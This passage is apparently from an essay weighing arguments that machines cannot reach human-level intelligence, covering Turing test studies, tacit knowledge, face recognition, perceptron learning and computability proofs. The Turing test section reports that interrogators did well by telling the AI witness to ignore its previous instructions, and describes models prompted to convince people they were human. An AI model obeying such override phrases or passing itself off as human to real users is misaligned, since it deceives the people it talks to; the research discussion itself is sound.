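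### Have language models passed?

Denning says that language models "will not attain the objective of the Turing test", which he describes as demonstrating machine thought indistinguishable from human thought. Turing's game requires only that the machine's conversation be indistinguishable from a person's, whatever produces it, because the interrogator sees nothing but typed answers.

By that standard, some models have passed. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Participants took turns as the interrogator and the person being questioned. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median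 of eight messages each.

The researchers gave some of the models only a basic prompt, which contained recent news, other useful facts, and instructions to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that they were human. They also instructed others to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They ran a second experiment with 205 people and a fixed length of fifteen minutes, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

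The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the AI for the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| System | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
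| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | not tested |

Turing predicted that interrogators would be wrong at least 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached that threshold even without the persona, about 25 years later than he predicted. With the persona, GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators that it was human more often than the real people did.

The effect of the persona prompt complicates both sides of the argument. The models could converse like a person but did not work out on their own what would seem human, even though they knew the aim of the game. Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, said that they may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". That looks like a gap in the unstated social knowledge Denning has in mind. But written instructions closed the gap, so most of what the models needed was already in their weights or could be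 put into words.

Other studies have given mixed results. In *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written them. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell real group discussions from simulated ones, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference to their success. The largest study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), ran 72,191 tests of 37 AI systems with 1,916 human judges, on tasks ranging from conversation to estimating colours. It found that the gap between AI and humans is narrowing.

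Fifteen minutes is still a short time to get to know someone. Jones and Bergen suggest tests that last hours, with expert interrogators, rewards for correct answers and a chance to practise. A model that passes with students and paid volunteers might fail such a test.

### What would a pass show?

The case for treating the game as evidence of thought starts from how people judge one another. Nobody can observe another person's thinking directly, and Turing remarked that we normally follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He compared the game to an oral examination, in which an examiner questions a student to find out whether they understand something or have learned it "parrot fashion". An interrogator can follow up on any answer that seems weak, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. In *Turing's Brainchild*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the game as ordinary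 scientific practice, arguing that thinking, whatever it is, should have effects that we can observe.

Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Most games were therefore "friendly conversation" rather than "aggressive probing", a distinction Rapaport borrows from Dennett. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate answers to such questions because their training text contains so much about things like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. A good answer is therefore poor evidence that the witness has had the experience.

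Whether a machine passes also depends on what interrogators expect of people and machines. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a model had to hide much of what it knew. Some interrogators took ELIZA for a person because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game may measure humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. But they argue that the models did not win by tricks alone, since each had to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

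In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi had dismissed Turing's imitation game, arguing that it tests only whether a machine can deceive us about what it is. John Searle's later Chinese Room thought experiment suggests that a program could pass without understanding a word. *RogueAI* (2026) adds that people can no longer treat fluent, appropriate text as a rare sign of a mind behind it, as they once could.

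These objections make a pass in a short chat weak evidence of thought, and Denning can accept every result in the table without contradicting himself. But if conversation cannot confirm thought, it cannot rule it out either, so his statement about language models has to rest on the argument from tacit knowledge. The results are relevant to one of Denning's five domains, everyday dealings with other people. The models chatted with strangers by text about as well as people did, though this is a small part of those dealings.

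## Can a machine learn what people know but cannot state?

Face recognition, Polanyi's own example of tacit knowledge, is now a problem for Denning's argument. People recognise a familiar face but cannot say how, so nobody could write the procedure down for a computer. If what people cannot state were also impossible to encode, machines would be unable to recognise faces. They can now do so, and the way they acquired the ability shows where Denning's inference from what cannot be stated to what cannot be encoded goes wrong.

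### Recognising a face

A modern face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. It reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold the operator chooses. It can fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative) or match photographs of different people (a false positive). Government users typically want false negatives below 5% with false positives at 0.1% or lower, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), and programs could not achieve this before neural networks. Current programs can keep false negatives below 1% with false positives below 0.0001%, or one in a million, on the kinds of image that governments use.

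People do much worse than machines with strangers' faces. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average person errs in 10–30% of judgements, depending on the test, though some people are almost always right and others barely beat guessing. The people and the machines were tested differently, so these figures do not give the exact gap between them. Polanyi also had in mind faces a person already knows, which people recognise far more reliably.

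Searching a database for one face among many is closer to Polanyi's example. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) recounts that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has tested face recognition programs since 1999, reported a 20-fold improvement in search accuracy between 2014 and 2018. Many developers' programs now do this well, and Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the accuracy gaps between them were narrowing.

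Poor images still reduce the programs' accuracy, and NIST's September results showed persistent differences between demographic groups, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. Searches also get harder as the database grows, because a larger one is more likely to contain a lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews work by Vareto and colleagues, who tested databases of 1,000 to 64,000 people and found that each doubling in size reduced accuracy by roughly the same amount.

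Researchers disagree about whether machines recognise faces as well as the best people do. Dunn, Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition*, say that neural networks at least equal the best human performers. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, tested Berlin police officers on authentic police material and consider the question unanswered for super-recognisers, people with exceptional face-recognition ability. But a machine with an ability that people could not describe is a counterexample to Denning's step even if some experts outperform it.

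Some people can describe part of how they recognise a face. According to Breeden (2026), in *The ears have it in NIST’s facial recognition research*, trained forensic examiners can often identify someone from one or two features, and they prefer to start with the ears. Professionals can apparently learn a method for part of what most people do without knowing how. But facial recognition programs did not get their ability from the examiners' method.

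### A rule that nobody wrote

The perceptron, which the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose an experienced inspector accepts one item and rejects another but cannot say why. Two measurements describe each item. The accepted item measures (2, 1) and gets the label +1, and the rejected item measures (1, 3) and gets the label −1. The perceptron has a weight for each measurement and one further adjustable number, the bias b, and it calculates

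score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

It accepts an item if the score is positive and rejects it if negative. The weights and bias start at 0.

The label times the score is positive when the perceptron's classification matches the inspector's. Whenever this product is zero or negative, the perceptron adds the label times the measurements to the weights, and the label to the bias. The table shows what happens when the perceptron processes the two items alternately.

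| Turn | Item | Label | Score | Label × score | Weights afterwards | Bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | +1 | 0 | 0 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | −1 | 6 | −6 | (1, −2) | 0 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | +1 | 0 | 0 | (3, −1) | 1 |
| 4 | (1, 3) | −1 | 1 | −1 | (2, −4) | 0 |
| 5 | (2, 1) | +1 | 0 | 0 | (4, −3) | 1 |
| 6 | (1, 3) | −1 | −4 | 4 | no change | no change |
| 7 | (2, 1) | +1 | 6 | 6 | no change | no change |

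On turn 2, for instance, the score is (2 × 1) + (1 × 3) + 1 = 6, so the perceptron would accept an item that the inspector rejected. It therefore subtracts (1, 3) from the weights and 1 from the bias. Each correction raises label times score for the current item by x₁² + x₂² + 1. This always moves that item's score in the right direction, but it may make the perceptron misclassify the other item. After five corrections, the perceptron classifies both correctly.

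The machine now accepts anything for which 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 is positive. People chose the measurements and the correction procedure, and the inspector supplied the labels, but nobody wrote that rule. The machine learned from the inspector's two verdicts, without an explanation of either. People who cannot explain how they recognise something can usually still say whether they recognise it, and a machine can learn from those answers.

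However, the learned rule may differ from the inspector's. Weights of (1, −1) with a bias of 0 also give the right answer for both items. But for an item measuring (3, 4), the perceptron's rule gives a score of 1 and accepts it, while the alternative gives −1 and rejects it. More examples would narrow the choice of rules, but a machine that matches a person's verdicts may still reach them on a different basis.

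### From two weights to billions

A perceptron given two measurements can only separate items with a straight line, so it cannot learn even a simple rule like "accept if exactly one of these two features is present". Networks with several layers can learn this rule because the earlier layers calculate new quantities for the later ones to use. Engineers then no longer have to choose the useful measurements. A face-recognition network can start from the brightness of individual pixels, and training finds the combinations that help to tell people apart.

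Large networks learn by small adjustments that reduce the error, instead of the perceptron's all-or-nothing corrections. If L, called the loss, measures the error, the adjustment to each weight w is

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with w, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The perceptron's rule is a special case. If the loss is minus label times score for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and η is 1, the formula gives the corrections in the table, counting a score of 0 as wrong.

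A language model learns to predict text without an inspector to label the examples, because the next word in the text serves as the label. After "a lovely little old", the label is whatever word the writer put next. If the model gave that word a probability p, the loss is −ln p, about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training reduces this loss, so it favours any pattern that improves the predictions, including unstated ones such as the order of adjectives.

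### Explaining and representing

Well before neural networks became good at recognising faces, Kurt Fenstermacher, an information systems researcher, argued in *The Tyranny of Tacit Knowledge* (2005) that knowledge people cannot explain may still have a formal representation. People need access to their knowledge to explain it, but a representation can exist without that access. For example, a pocket calculator's circuits encode a method for finding square roots, though the calculator cannot report the method.

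Fenstermacher also argued that a computer might do the same task with a different representation, even if nobody could formalise knowledge as it exists in a person's mind. Face networks seem to be an example, since engineers did not build them by copying the contents of anyone's brain. These arguments show that people's failure to describe tacit knowledge is a poor reason for thinking that machines cannot acquire it, though they do not show that machines can acquire all of it.

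Dreyfus reasoned about driving much as Denning reasons about the violin. Lowney (2026) recalls in *The Rise of the Machine* that Dreyfus claimed computers could never drive cars because the skill resists explicit instructions. A trained network does not need them, and some of Polanyi's admirers now see neural networks as evidence in his favour. In *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, Lowney (2026) calls recent progress in AI "a strong validation" of Polanyi's account of knowing, because networks model thought, language and bodily habits better than earlier programs did. Lowney still sees a boundary between living and mechanical systems. But Polanyi may have been right about how people know things and wrong to think that machines must work by explicit principles.

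Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, described the change in "Polanyi's Revenge", a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM. AI systems could play chess and reason from experts' rules long before they could recognise faces or voices, whereas babies develop in nearly the reverse order. Machines became good at perception only when the internet supplied enough labelled examples for them to find patterns people could not describe.

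The "revenge" was that researchers then began making machines learn everything from examples, even things people could have told them. In one project, a system learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle has simple rules. Kambhampati had also heard of companies that turned their written procedures into data so that a machine could learn the procedures from it.

Kambhampati's complaint is almost the opposite of Denning's, since he thought machines were missing explicit knowledge. Language models have eased that problem, because people can give them written instructions, such as the persona prompt that helped GPT-4.5 pass as human.

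### Do language models have tacit knowledge?

Budding applies Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge to language models. Under this definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nobody stored the rule explicitly but something inside the system corresponds to it and produces the answers. An expert system, by contrast, has *explicit* knowledge of a rule if the rule is in its database, where an observer could read it. Tacit knowledge requires more than *conforming* to a rule, which means only giving the answers the rule would give. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat".

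Davies set three conditions:

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something. A language model meets this condition because its inputs and outputs are words.
- *Causal systematicity*: when several inputs share a meaning, a common internal mechanism must handle them. One mechanism should deal with the location of the Eiffel Tower, however people phrase the question. A system that had memorised each question separately would fail.
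- *Syntactic structure*: inputs that share a meaning must also share a physical property that engages the mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks failed the condition of syntactic structure. A network represents "coffee" by a pattern of activity that differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and no single property is common to all the patterns for "coffee". Budding replies that similarity is enough. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists, which can engage the same mechanism. Budding's reply weakens Davies's condition, so anyone who insists on the original can still reject Budding's conclusion.

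The evidence for causal systematicity comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer completed a factual sentence correctly, then restored it piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. They also changed weights in those parts to give the model a new "fact", for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and did not affect unrelated facts. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the change should have affected only one of them.

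The results were imperfect, and Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the experiments located the right mechanism. Philosophers also dispute whether such a mechanism amounts to knowledge, since knowing the capital of France seems to require some concept of France.

Another difficulty in using this argument against Denning is that Davies's definition concerns how a *system* holds a rule, while Denning is concerned with what *people* cannot express. Most people can easily say where the Eiffel Tower is, so that example does not involve the kind of knowledge Denning means. Budding gives good reason to think that a language model can contain a working rule that nobody put there, but face recognition is better evidence that such a rule can do what people do with knowledge they cannot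 state.

### The reply from unrecorded knowledge

Denning's best reply, from his 2024 Communications of the ACM column with Rousse, is that a machine can learn only from what somebody has recorded. A defender of this view could add that face recognition was an easy case because the internet happened to be full of photographs with names attached.

The reply is stronger for some kinds of tacit knowledge than for others, because some leave behind much more evidence. The table is an interpretation and does not come from Denning.

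| Tacit knowledge | Where it leaves traces | What the traces may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Word order and tone | Text and recorded speech | People who seldom write or appear in recordings |
| Recognising faces and voices | Labelled photographs and recordings | The grounds for each judgement |
| Where to look | Eye-tracking records | What the viewer makes of what they see |
| Touch, pressure and balance | Video, force sensors and motion sensors | Forces that a camera cannot show |
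| The customs of one family or workplace | Mostly conduct that nobody records | Nearly everything |
| What an experience feels like | What people say and do about it | Possibly the feeling itself |

Denning and Rousse give an example that fits the first row. They say it would be jarring if a waiter at an expensive restaurant talked like the cashier at a late-night fast-food place. Few people could write out the rules for either way of talking, but anyone could hear the difference in a recording. A transcript would preserve much of that difference.

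Eye-tracking data can directly test Denning's statement that nobody knows what to measure in the body to find tacit knowledge. Dunn and colleagues used eye-tracking records from 37 super-recognisers and 68 typical viewers. Super-recognisers' ability has a strong genetic basis and people gain little of it through training, so it is close to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge. The viewers studied unfamiliar faces for five seconds each, usually through a spotlight that followed their gaze and showed as little as 12% of the face.

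The researchers then reconstructed what had reached each viewer's eyes, sharp where the viewer had looked and blurred elsewhere. They gave these images to nine face recognition networks to match with full photographs. The networks did better with what typical viewers had looked at than with randomly chosen parts of the face, and better still with what super-recognisers had looked at. The super-recognisers' advantage was small and only just statistically significant in the main analysis, but it remained after the researchers allowed for super-recognisers having seen more of the face. Gaze is only the start of recognising someone, but it is a measurable part of the skill, and a machine could use it without any super-recogniser having to describe it.

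Machines do not always need to get tacit knowledge from people. Face-recognition networks learned mainly from pictures of faces, not from studies of how people recognise them. A robot might learn to balance from its own falls as well as from human demonstrations. Culture is harder to learn without people, because what counts as rude in a particular office depends on what the people there do and expect. Denning's reply is therefore more persuasive about customs than about perception.

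Any tacit knowledge that affects what someone says, does or chooses leaves a trace that someone could in principle record. A machine could perform just as well without knowledge that affects none of these. Denning could reply that human-level intelligence takes more than performance, since he also wants a machine to know what its words mean. But that argument is about understanding and no longer depends on what the training data contain.

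Even if a machine could in principle learn a skill from the traces it leaves, those traces may be too rare, or too hard to separate from everything else going on, for any practical amount of training to recover the skill. For example, experienced firefighters may sense that a floor is about to give way, but this may show in only a handful of decisions that nobody filmed. Denning and Rousse also point out that text written by language models is now polluting the internet, which makes the human traces there harder to find. So the reply supports the weaker version of Denning's claim, but not the stronger one.

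### Machine tacit knowledge

Denning thinks that machines can have tacit knowledge. "Machines cannot read our tacit knowledge and we cannot read theirs", he says in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*. The term "machine tacit knowledge" is the announcement's paraphrase.

This is a large concession. Denning holds that computers need encodings, so a neural network's tacit knowledge must be encoded, presumably in its weights. Knowledge can therefore be tacit and still be encoded. Denning might reply that weights are not a "symbolic form", the phrase in the announcement's definition of tacit knowledge. But then a network could still learn knowledge that cannot be put into symbols.

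The remaining dispute is whether a machine's unstated knowledge can be the same kind as a person's. Some evidence suggests that it differs. Budding describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses but was relying on a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training set. Kambhampati mentions that surgeons' skin markings beside harmless moles could mislead a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma. In both cases the machine learned a real pattern in its examples, but not the one people wanted.

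Such mistakes support Denning's description of machines as alien, but they do not show that the divide is "uncrossable". Engineers can remove the watermarks or add pictures without them. The super-recogniser study also suggests some common ground, because the parts of a face that skilled people chose to look at were more useful to the networks too. This may be because some parts of a face are more informative to any observer. Meng and colleagues also found and changed some of the knowledge in GPT-J, so machine knowledge is not completely unreadable, though it is unclear how far such methods can go.

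If "human" tacit knowledge means knowledge that forms in a living human body, no machine can have it, but this follows from the definition and doesn't limit what a machine can do. To support his conclusion about AGI, Denning needs to show that human intelligence depends on something that machine knowledge cannot replace. Machines already match faces better than most people do. Whether machine knowledge can also replace human tacit knowledge in conversation, culture and skilled movement depends on what machines turn out to be able to do, unless someone can prove that part of human intelligence is impossible to compute.

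## Is there proof that human intelligence cannot be computed?

Denning has doubted for decades that intelligence is computable, though not always as firmly. He and Lewis titled their 2019 American Scientist article "Intelligence May Not Be Computable", but ended it with the "tantalizing" conclusion that human intelligence "is not computable". In his 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, he returned to the milder claim, calling the computability of intelligence one of three "questionable assumptions" behind the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines will close in on AGI by 2029. Neither article contains a proof. In 2019, Denning and Lewis ranked machines by what they could learn and found none in the top two levels, but this shows only that nobody had built one.

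### What "not computable" means

A function is computable if some step-by-step procedure gives the right output for every input. Some functions are not, and the standard example is the halting problem, which goes back to Turing's work in 1936. The task is to say, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. No program can do this, and the proof is short:

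1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then does the opposite. If H answers "it stops", D runs for ever, and if H answers "it runs for ever", D stops.
3. Give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D, D does the opposite, so H is wrong. H therefore cannot exist.

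The claim that human intelligence cannot be computed rules out every possible program, including those nobody has thought of yet. The claim that we do not know how to describe it is much weaker, because it is about what people know at present. It is also a separate claim, since whether people can describe a task does not determine whether a program can do it. The halting problem can be described in one sentence, but no program can solve it. Programs recognise faces well, even though people cannot fully describe how they do it themselves.

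Strict non-computability is also hard to establish for a creature with a finite life. A table of one person's replies to every typed conversation that could take place within an hour would be unimaginably large but finite, and a program can look up an answer in any finite table. A program that gives the right replies therefore exists in the mathematical sense, even though the table would be too large to build and impossible to fill in. If something does prevent human-level AI, it may well be the difficulty of finding or running the right program.

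### Denning's 1990 argument and Penrose

In the 1990 column, Denning based his claim about consciousness on people's ability to step outside any one interpretation of the world, notice what it leaves out and devise another. He argued that an algorithm is stuck with one interpretation. He foresaw the objection that a program might change its interpretations as it runs, and answered that the rules for changing them "constitute an interpretation themselves".

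The problem with this answer is that it would apply to people too. When engineers train a neural network, the rule for adjusting the weights stays the same, but the way the network classifies things may change completely. If the unchanging rule makes the network's interpretation fixed, then the unchanging laws of physics would make a person's interpretation fixed as well. To avoid this conclusion, Denning has to claim that brains do something no computable law describes. He found support for that idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), by the Oxford mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose.

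Penrose based his argument partly on a 1931 proof by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, and Penrose after him, that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician's mind cannot be such a system. The usual reply is that the statement is true only if the system is consistent, that a mathematician whose mind was a very complicated system might have no way to check its consistency, and that real mathematicians make mistakes. Turing had already pointed out in his 1950 paper that although machines have proven limits, nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them.

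Penrose also pointed out that people keep solving problems for which no general algorithm exists. But programs can solve some cases of such problems too. As Rapaport notes, we can tell whether some particular programs will halt, even though no method works for all of them. Savelyev (2018) tried to avoid the difficulties of the Lucas–Penrose argument by constructing a weaker statement related to Gödel's for a system that includes a human being, and concluded that some thought is not computable. None of these arguments is as widely accepted as the halting proof.

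Penrose's other argument, from physics, was that events at the quantum level might follow definite laws that no computer can calculate. If thought depends on such events, any simulation of a brain would leave something out. Today's quantum theory gives little support for this, because an ordinary computer can in principle calculate how a finite quantum system will behave to any desired accuracy, though it may take an enormous time. Penrose was relying on a theory that physicists had not yet found. Denning conceded that the suggestions were "not provable given our current state of knowledge". He still thought they exposed a gap in the case for thinking machines, because its supporters simply assumed that computable equations govern the brain.

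### Can a computer simulate a brain?

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland defended that assumption in a 1990 debate with Searle, which Denning reviewed in the same column. They argued that a brain is a finite web of neurons that each obey the laws of physics. Equations relate all the signals in the web, so a powerful enough computer could solve the equations and do what the brain does.

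A more general version uses the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. According to this principle, a universal computing machine (for Deutsch, a quantum computer) can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If the principle is true and a brain is such a system, a computer can simulate a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a sequel to their book, raise three objections:

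- The principle is a conjecture about physics, and nobody has proved it.
- A simulation needs the right equations and the brain's exact starting state. That means data on roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody can measure.
- Even an exact simulation would follow only one course of events, so it could not predict what an open environment will do next.

The first objection is correct, so the simulation argument is not a proof either. The second is a serious practical difficulty, though a simulation might not need every particle. The Churchlands' version follows the signals between neurons, and nobody knows how much detail would be enough. The third is weak, because people cannot predict an open environment either. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that a human brain can respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and an exact simulation of one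 would respond the same way.

Searle objected instead that a simulation of thinking need not think, just as a simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything. Rapaport replies in *Will AI Succeed?* that some simulations actually do what they simulate. A computer that composes in the style of Bach writes music, whether or not the music is good. Searle might still be right that a simulated brain need not understand anything, but if it gave all the right answers, it would match what people can do even without understanding them.

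### Are people too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system such as a human being. They define a complex system as one that evolves, depends on its context, never settles into equilibrium and has no stable set of possible states. They do not claim that the mind is anything more than physical.

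The formal part of their case concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the money grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps going will win about half the rounds. A win and a loss multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a fall of about 5% a round, so almost every player is eventually ruined even though the average grows.

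In machine learning, a network's error on its training examples is a good guide to its later error only if the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as they did in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition is never met because human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

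But the lack of a guarantee does not mean the network will fail. Peters's gamble is not ergodic, yet a few lines of code can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems lack the regularity that makes the gamble easy to model. They would then have to show that human behaviour has too little regularity for AGI. It clearly has some, since they accept that language models have learned mostly correct syntax.

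Rapaport, replying to the first edition of their book, asked for the kind of proof that exists for the halting problem. The book claimed that kind of impossibility, "for a priori reasons of mathematics", but supported the claim with a survey of existing methods and the doubts of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that mathematics would ever advance far enough. Rapaport answered that experts before Newton and Leibniz might have been just as doubtful about calculus.

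Rapaport also denied that AGI needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith wanted self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are far less reliable than that, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than human drivers would be good enough. Every model leaves something out, and people also act on incomplete models of the world. Rapaport compared the book's argument to saying that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

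Landgrebe and Smith partly retreat from this position in their 2026 paper. Its abstract still calls AGI "mathematically impossible", but they now assert the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models and say they are not claiming that a complex system's behaviour is "uncomputable once known". Their new claim is close to how Rapaport had described their result.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

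In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present the only formal theorem that directly addresses building AGI through machine learning. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a person must exist. They ask whether machine learning could find that program from examples in a realistic time.

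In their formal problem, a fictional engineer called Dr Ingenia receives examples of situations and of what people did in them. Each situation s is a string of n binary digits. Out of a set B of possible behaviours, a smaller set Bₛ is human-like in that situation. Dr Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. If 5 of 100 behaviours suit each situation, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. Dr Ingenia has error-free data, can use any learning method, present or future, and doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable under these easy conditions, the real one must be harder.

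Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which takes a thousandth of a second at a billion steps a second. At the same speed, a method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 40 trillion years. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as whether a host can seat guests at three tables with no two enemies together. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for one NP-hard problem would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

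The proof connects Dr Ingenia's task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs (x, y), where y is 0 or 1. Either some short program always predicts y from x, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. If a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task existed, one could give it pairs from the source and test the resulting program on new pairs. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

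Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. The contradiction arises only if the learning method works on *any* source of examples that a computer can generate quickly, including sources that are hopeless to learn, such as one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic function. But AGI requires a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Such a method could still fail on scrambled data, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

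Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint is intractable, when in fact it is easy. The proof would also rule out learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but neural networks learned to do this well in 2012. They succeeded partly because their inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method, suited natural images.

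A defender could reply that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include patterns that are impossible to learn. Guerzhoy answers that learning these patterns may become easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, failure is unsurprising, and a person without the key would fail too.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the claimed proof that AGI is intractable, though Guerzhoy stresses that nobody has proved that it is tractable either. Children are also evidence that the theorem does not limit all learning, since they come to behave like people after a few years of limited experience. Evolution gave children a good starting point, and engineers may never find an equally good one for machines, but the theorem does not show that they can't.

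Van Rooij and Guest have since made the claim stronger. The 2024 paper called human-like AI "astronomically unlikely" within the next few decades. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, they wrote that the sun would die out before machine learning created AGI. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release for that article, van Rooij said that AI systems can "never" be trained to human level. Even without Guerzhoy's objection, NP-hardness would not justify "never", because it describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with size, and particular cases can still be easy.

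A theorem in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) helps explain the dispute. A system's average score on a set of tasks depends on how the tasks are weighted, and the lowest possible average equals its score on its worst task. For example, a system that scores 0.9 on nine tasks and 0 on a tenth averages 0.81 if all ten count equally, but 0 if only the tenth counts. Anyone who claims that a system has reached AGI therefore has to specify which tasks matter and how much. Claims that AGI is impossible need the same precision, but van Rooij and colleagues' proof does not specify which distribution human behaviour follows.

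### Would any of these arguments support Denning?

| Argument | What it would establish if sound | Consequence for Denning |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | No program can reproduce all human thought | Supports "never", but not because of tacit knowledge |
| Denning, 1990 | No algorithm can be conscious | Supports his conclusion only if AGI has to be conscious |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Nobody can obtain the models that AGI needs | Supports his conclusion, but not the claim that intelligence is non-computable |
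| van Rooij and colleagues | No method can learn human-like behaviour in a realistic time | Supports a very long wait, but assumes that thinking is computable |
| Brain simulation | Some computer could do what a brain does | Refutes "never" in principle, but gives no idea of when |

Of these arguments, Landgrebe and Smith's comes closest to Denning's concern with tacit knowledge. At the end of the 2026 paper, they say that human behaviour depends mostly on an unconscious practical intelligence, for which "no pertinent training data could ever be made available". This is almost the same as Denning and Rousse's claim that tacit knowledge cannot be recorded, and neither pair offers a theorem to support it. Only experiments can settle whether recordings of skilled people contain enough for a machine to learn from.

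## Have machines acquired common sense, context and culture?

The best-known attempt to give machines common sense is Cyc, the database of everyday facts that Denning cites as evidence against human-like AI.

### Forty years of typing

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave examples of facts the program contained. People have to be awake to eat. They can usually see each other's noses, but not each other's hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Facts like these rarely appear in print, even in children's books, because they would confuse or insult the reader.

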